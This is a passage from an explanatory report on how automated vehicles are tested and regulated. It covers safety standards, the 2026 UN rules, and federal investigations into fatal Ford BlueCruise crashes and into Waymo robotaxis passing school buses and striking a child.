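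A car can make a mistake without either an equipment defect or a gap in its training data. Uber's engineers, for example, wrote a rule that discarded an object's earlier positions, and adding training pictures would not have changed that rule. The essay therefore goes too far when it says that a car that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has, by definition, met something it was under-trained on.

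### Simulation, staged tests and near misses

Kalra and Paddock recommended adding simulation, staged scenarios and pilot projects to road testing, and researchers have since tried to learn more from each test mile. Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?* describes a method from Mcity, a test centre at the University of Michigan. Researchers there analysed 40 million kilometres of ordinary driving, picked out the difficult interactions and repeated them without the uneventful driving in between. By their account, 1,600 test kilometres can replace between 480,000 and 160 million kilometres on the road, which is 300 to 100,000 times the distance.

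The saving applies to situations that the recordings contain, such as another car cutting in. But 40 million kilometres is about 25 million miles, and in Koopman's second world a car would meet only about 25 of the 100,000 surprises over that distance. Repeating those more efficiently doesn't test the car on the rest. Mcity (2019) therefore combines the method with tests of basic driving skills and "corner cases" that push a car to its limits. People have to choose the corner cases, and in his 2018 slides Koopman makes the same objection to simulation and closed courses: "Only tests things you have thought of!"

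Near misses happen on the road, so nobody has to imagine them. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a possible safety argument in which a company reports unusual situations and responds to near misses before a similar case causes harm. Suppose one in 100 encounters with a surprise causes an injury. In the first of Koopman's worlds, engineers who fix each surprise after it first appears can expect about one injury before they have fixed all 100. In the second, almost every surprise is new, so injuries continue at nearly the same rate, about one every 100 million miles.

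Koopman and colleagues add that such an argument has to account for cases that occur together, for example when the first snow of winter affects a whole fleet on one morning. A near miss with a pedestrian may also go unrecorded if the detector fails to mark someone who then steps back onto the kerb. To find these near misses, companies need a second source, such as another sensor, a larger model that reviews recordings afterwards, or reports from the public.

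Koopman's essay describes remote assistants, people who advise a car when its software flags uncertainty, as the industry's actual answer to rare situations. This works only if the software detects that uncertainty, and a detector that produces no box for a person gives no signal to request help.

### What the safety standards require

Three standards deal with these problems in different ways, and none of them prescribes a number of test pedestrians.

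ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The Tempe crash is an example, since no sensor or computer had broken down. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) explains, developers have to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. They also have to consider whether the conditions that trigger a failure tend to occur in certain scenarios. Reflective clothing, for instance, is probably much more common at night-time roadworks than on streets in general.

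Whether a scenario counts as known depends partly on the definition. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for producing test scenarios, counts a scenario as known if it comes from real observations, an existing database or expert knowledge. By that definition, a wheelchair user travelling backwards has been a known scenario at least since Treviranus described one, and developers should test for it specifically.

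Showing that unknown scenarios cause at most one hazardous failure per million encounters again takes about 3 million encounters without such a failure. ISO 21448 leaves developers to set and justify that limit, and to decide which data represent real road conditions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) questions whether this approach can always work. If many different rare scenarios together account for much of the risk, finding enough of the unknown hazardous ones may cost more than any company can afford, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

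UL 4600, an American safety standard, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer has to argue that the training and test data are adequate for the operational design domain, and an independent assessor examines the argument. The standard lists many hazards for developers to consider but sets no minimum level of performance. A developer can therefore decide how finely to divide pedestrians into groups, though an assessor can challenge a safety case that treats them all as one group.

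ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, directly addresses AI in road vehicles and is the most relevant to coverage gaps. It treats a dataset as a safety-related part of the product. Developers derive data requirements from the system's safety requirements, check the data against them, and update the data as conditions change. This should lead them to count children or wheelchair users if the requirements mention those groups. But ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't list groups or set a minimum number of examples, so a kind of pedestrian missing from the requirements can also be missing from the data.

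### What the law requires

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules mainly require manufacturers to have audited safety processes, run credible tests, provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), but the global technical regulation still depends on each country's own rule-making. The rules don't cover driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

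*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, says the draft rule relies on safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics. Such a rule sets no maximum miss rate for pedestrians overall, let alone for children at night. An authority could still ask for results by subgroup when it reviews a manufacturer's evidence.

National and European laws come closest to subgroup testing where they prescribe particular mannequins. The US rule on automatic emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024, includes tests with an adult and a child mannequin. These tests cover two body sizes in a few fixed manoeuvres, and a car can pass without being tested on a wheelchair user. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark for driving as a whole. The EU's AI Act requires representative data for high-risk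 systems, but as adopted in 2024 it left cars mainly to separate vehicle approval law. None of these laws sets a maximum miss rate for each subgroup of pedestrians.

*Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2024) argues that companies should avoid placing unequal risk on particular groups, even if the average risk is low. A regulator that agreed could name 20 subgroups and ask for 300 independent encounters with each, or 6,000 in total. Random sampling would need 3 million pedestrians to include 300 from a single group that makes up one in 10,000.

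## Federal investigations of cars already in service, 2024 to 2026

Companies in the US can put cars on the road without first testing them on hundreds of people from each subgroup, so some weaknesses are discovered only once the cars are in service. Since 2024, federal agencies have investigated two fatal crashes involving Fords in a hands-free driving mode, Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, and a Waymo that struck a child. The evidence points mainly to design choices, a software change and human error. Gaps in training data may have contributed to some of these incidents, but no investigator has shown that they did.

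### Two Fords and three stopped cars

BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system, steers the car and controls its speed. On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in a highway work zone in Philadelphia. The drivers of all three stopped cars died. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Fords were travelling at about 75 and 72 mph, and neither the drivers nor the software braked or steered before impact.

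The Ford in Philadelphia recorded what its combined camera and radar system registered ahead during the last two seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle registered ahead | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving | 233 feet |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | |
| 0.4 | Stationary | 49 feet |
| 0.2 | Stationary | 26 feet |

The moving vehicle was probably a car whose driver had just swerved around the stopped ones. The Ford was traveling at about 71 mph and detected the first stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact. The detection had a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the Ford's automatic emergency braking required a 5. Even full braking for those 0.4 seconds would have slowed the Ford by less than 9 mph. The NTSB thinks this late detection most likely came from the radar, since the camera had not identified a threat.

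### Ford's trade-off with false braking

Two systems could have slowed the Fords. One was the adaptive cruise control within BlueCruise, but Ford had designed it not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. "Stationary" meant that the sensors had never registered the vehicle as moving. Ford told the NTSB it was concerned that the software would mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car and brake suddenly in front of other traffic. A faster car has to identify objects from further away, where such mistakes are more likely. Uber had a similar reason for the delay that suppressed braking in Tempe.

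The other system was automatic emergency braking. According to the owner's manual, it worked for moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed, though less well at night. But Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at night and at highway speed. Radar also picks up overpasses and other fixed structures, so manufacturers might not let a radar signal alone trigger emergency braking.

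One second before the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's camera also recorded what appeared to be the shape of a person beside the stopped car. Ford had designed the braking system to detect pedestrians only at speeds up to 50 mph. The car was traveling at 71 mph, so more training pictures of people standing beside broken-down cars would have made no difference unless Ford had also raised that limit.

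Ford's rule is enough to explain why the cruise control didn't respond, and there is no evidence of a data gap there. A data gap is possible for the camera, because its training pictures may have included few cars stopped in a traffic lane at night. But the camera also had to work in the dark, on a curve, and with another car that may have blocked its view until shortly before the crash. The NTSB does not discuss how Ford or its suppliers trained the camera's software. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module failed to record the crash, so nobody knows what the camera and radar detected.

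### Tests that stopped at 50 mph

Three organisations had tested how the 2022 Mach-E responded to a stopped car ahead, and it did well in all their tests. The table compares the highest speeds in their test procedures with the speeds in the two crashes.

| Test or crash | Speed |
|---|---|
| IIHS, automatic braking | 25 mph |
| US government rating programme, automatic braking | 25 mph |
| US government rating programme, collision warning | 45 mph |
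| Euro NCAP, a European rating programme | 50 mph |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph |

The tests included the right kind of obstacle, but Ford let drivers use BlueCruise hands-free at up to 80 mph. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' warning and braking systems. A track test at 70 mph would probably have revealed this shortfall, although Ford already knew about the limit it had set for the cruise control, which the owner's manual did not mention.

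The federal rule on automatic emergency braking, which applies to most new vehicles from September 2029, requires cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph and at least to start braking at up to 90 mph, day and night. A car travelling at 62 mph has to start braking about 146 feet away to stop in time. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the same distance. It cites a study in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

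### The drivers' part in the Ford crashes

Both of the NTSB's statements of probable cause focus on the drivers. In San Antonio, the driver failed to respond to the Honda because they were distracted, probably by the navigation system. The NTSB attributed this distraction to overreliance on the automation. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane, where it may have stopped because its driver was drunk.

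In Philadelphia, the NTSB concluded that the driver failed to respond because of the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It again cited overreliance on the automation, and this time also misuse. It listed the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the work zone's limit, and Ford's design, which allowed that speed, as contributing factors. Unlike in San Antonio, it did not include the system's failure to detect the stopped cars.

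Ford's driver-monitoring camera classified the Philadelphia driver as attentive, with high confidence, throughout the five seconds before impact. Her eyes pointed forwards, but a picture taken two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone in her line of sight. The software measured the direction of her gaze and could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

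### Robotaxis that passed school buses

Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off, and continued along its other side. NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

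In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, whose software it had already updated. It explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated August 20, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With this release, the software could classify a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on.

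The first 100 million miles came before that release, so they could not have revealed a fault it introduced. The first known case occurred about a week, or roughly two million miles, after Waymo deployed the release widely. A long safe record may therefore be weak evidence of how safe a new version is, even if engineers have changed only one part of it. However, the August release may not explain every incident. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, a period that began before the release.

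Waymo says the cars had already stopped or were stopping for the buses when the fault occurred. That account does not support blaming the fault on a shortage of training pictures of school buses. The new prediction method may have learned from too few examples of stopped buses, but Waymo's recall report does not describe how the method was trained or tested. Engineers could have checked for the fault by running the new software on recordings of earlier encounters with stopped buses. If 3,000 independent encounters had produced no failures, the 3/n rule would have ruled out a failure rate above one in 1,000 with about 95% confidence.

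Waymo added that no collisions had resulted and that the cars could still detect people while passing a bus. The detection claim matters because, in one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

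Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17 after what it called successful validation. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Austin's school district had told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had made software updates. Some of these may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update. The district had documented 19 incidents by the time an NHTSA official emailed Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The official asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested, and Waymo declined.

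The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, well after the update. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo drove past the bus, and another car followed.

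The software correctly stopped and requested help, but the worker gave the wrong answer. This human error differs from the failure that concerned Koopman, in which software does not request help. Testing the detector alone would not have revealed the worker's error, but engineers could have tested the workers by sending them recordings of buses with known signals.

A data gap could still explain why the car needed to ask. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo had collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise them. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later said the company was working with the district to "collect data on different lighting patterns and different conditions", according to The Verge (2026). This suggests that Waymo considered its data on bus lights incomplete, and is the best evidence of a coverage gap in any of these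 investigations. The evidence is indirect, because Waymo may have wanted the recordings for testing rather than training, and better data might not have prevented the incidents.

### Did the update work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether Waymo's remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on November 17, 2025. The total number of incidents is hidden, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

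The update did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. The August release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the update, while the period afterwards could be much longer. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 60 in the 50 weeks after. Then 60% of the incidents would have come afterwards, even though the weekly number fell from 4.4 to 1.2. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. It would also have to separate out violations caused by a remote worker's mistake, which the update was not designed to correct.

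Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can issue a citation only if someone notices or records the violation. The first case that Waymo traced to the August release, for example, did not lead to a citation.

When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Peña added that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that figure doesn't measure how often the cars pass stopped school buses. Waymo's claim about the update could be true, since human drivers often break this law too, as five other vehicles did when they passed the Austin bus. Testing the claim requires the number of violations and the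 number of stopped buses encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers. Twenty violations would be one in 50 if the cars had met 1,000 stopped buses, and one in 5,000 if they had met 100,000.

An Austin school official named Pickford said in The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". Cars that run the same software can all repeat an error until the company corrects it. A correction can also reach the whole fleet within days, but only if engineers have found the right cause.

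### Floods, roadworks and police officers

Waymo's cars had trouble with other uncommon situations in 2026. In April, the company began a recall after an empty car encountered a flooded road (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). In June, another recall followed 13 incidents involving construction zones (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, 2026). Waymo kept its cars off freeways until June 25, after it had begun to update them (NHTSA recall report, 2026).

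In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). To obey an officer, a car has to detect a person, recognise the gesture and keep waiting. Cars that failed to stay stopped had presumably stopped at first, which suggests that the fault came after detection.

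A data gap is possible in each of these cases, but none of the accounts shows one. An engineer could easily have thought to include floods, roadworks and police officers in a list of test cases and still missed the particular combinations that caused trouble.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also a preliminary report, describes how she got out of a queued car and quickly crossed the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, when she had almost crossed its path from the left. She reported minor injuries.

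Studies of research detectors have found that they miss children more often than adults, but the preliminary report contains no evidence that this happened here. The car braked, which suggests that its software had detected her. The NTSB does not say when she became visible, when the software detected her, or how fast the car was going when it hit her. At 17 mph, a car travels 25 feet a second and needs about 12 feet to stop on a dry road once it is braking hard. A half-second delay would therefore double the distance it needs.

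The evidence does not support a failure linked to the girl's age, though the software may have detected her late. If it did, the SUV could be the reason, because it would hide a child more completely than an adult. Waymo could test this by running its software on the recorded scene, then running it again with the girl replaced by an adult who comes into view at the same moment.

In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA set out to examine whether the car was cautious enough, given that it was driving near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. This question is broader than detection, because a car can detect every visible child and still drive too fast for a street where another may run out. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026.

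### What investigators could not see

In investigating the Ford crashes, the NTSB relied on published test procedures and did not test whether current camera and radar systems can detect a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. It also depended on data that Ford had chosen to record, and needed Ford's help to retrieve and decrypt them. The Philadelphia recording included six camera images of 120 by 160 pixels, taken one second apart. These data show that the camera had not identified a threat, but they do not show the reason.

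Manufacturers may not know that a crash has happened. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving driver assistance systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the total, while nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. The NTSB thinks NHTSA's database is incomplete, because many cars do not automatically notify their manufacturer of a relevant crash. It recommended that NHTSA require such notifications, and that new cars record when these systems are active, what alerts they give and which faults occur. These records would not include training data or the results of a company's internal tests.

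In a letter of December 3, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, the results of all related tests and simulations, and videos showing the paths the software had predicted for other road users. It also asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped buses. Complete answers would let NHTSA calculate a failure rate and check whether Waymo had tested the August release on stopped buses. But NHTSA did not explicitly ask for training data, such as the number of labelled buses with each pattern of flashing lights. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether the car in Austin requested help because its software had been trained on too few such buses or because its sensors had not captured the lights clearly.
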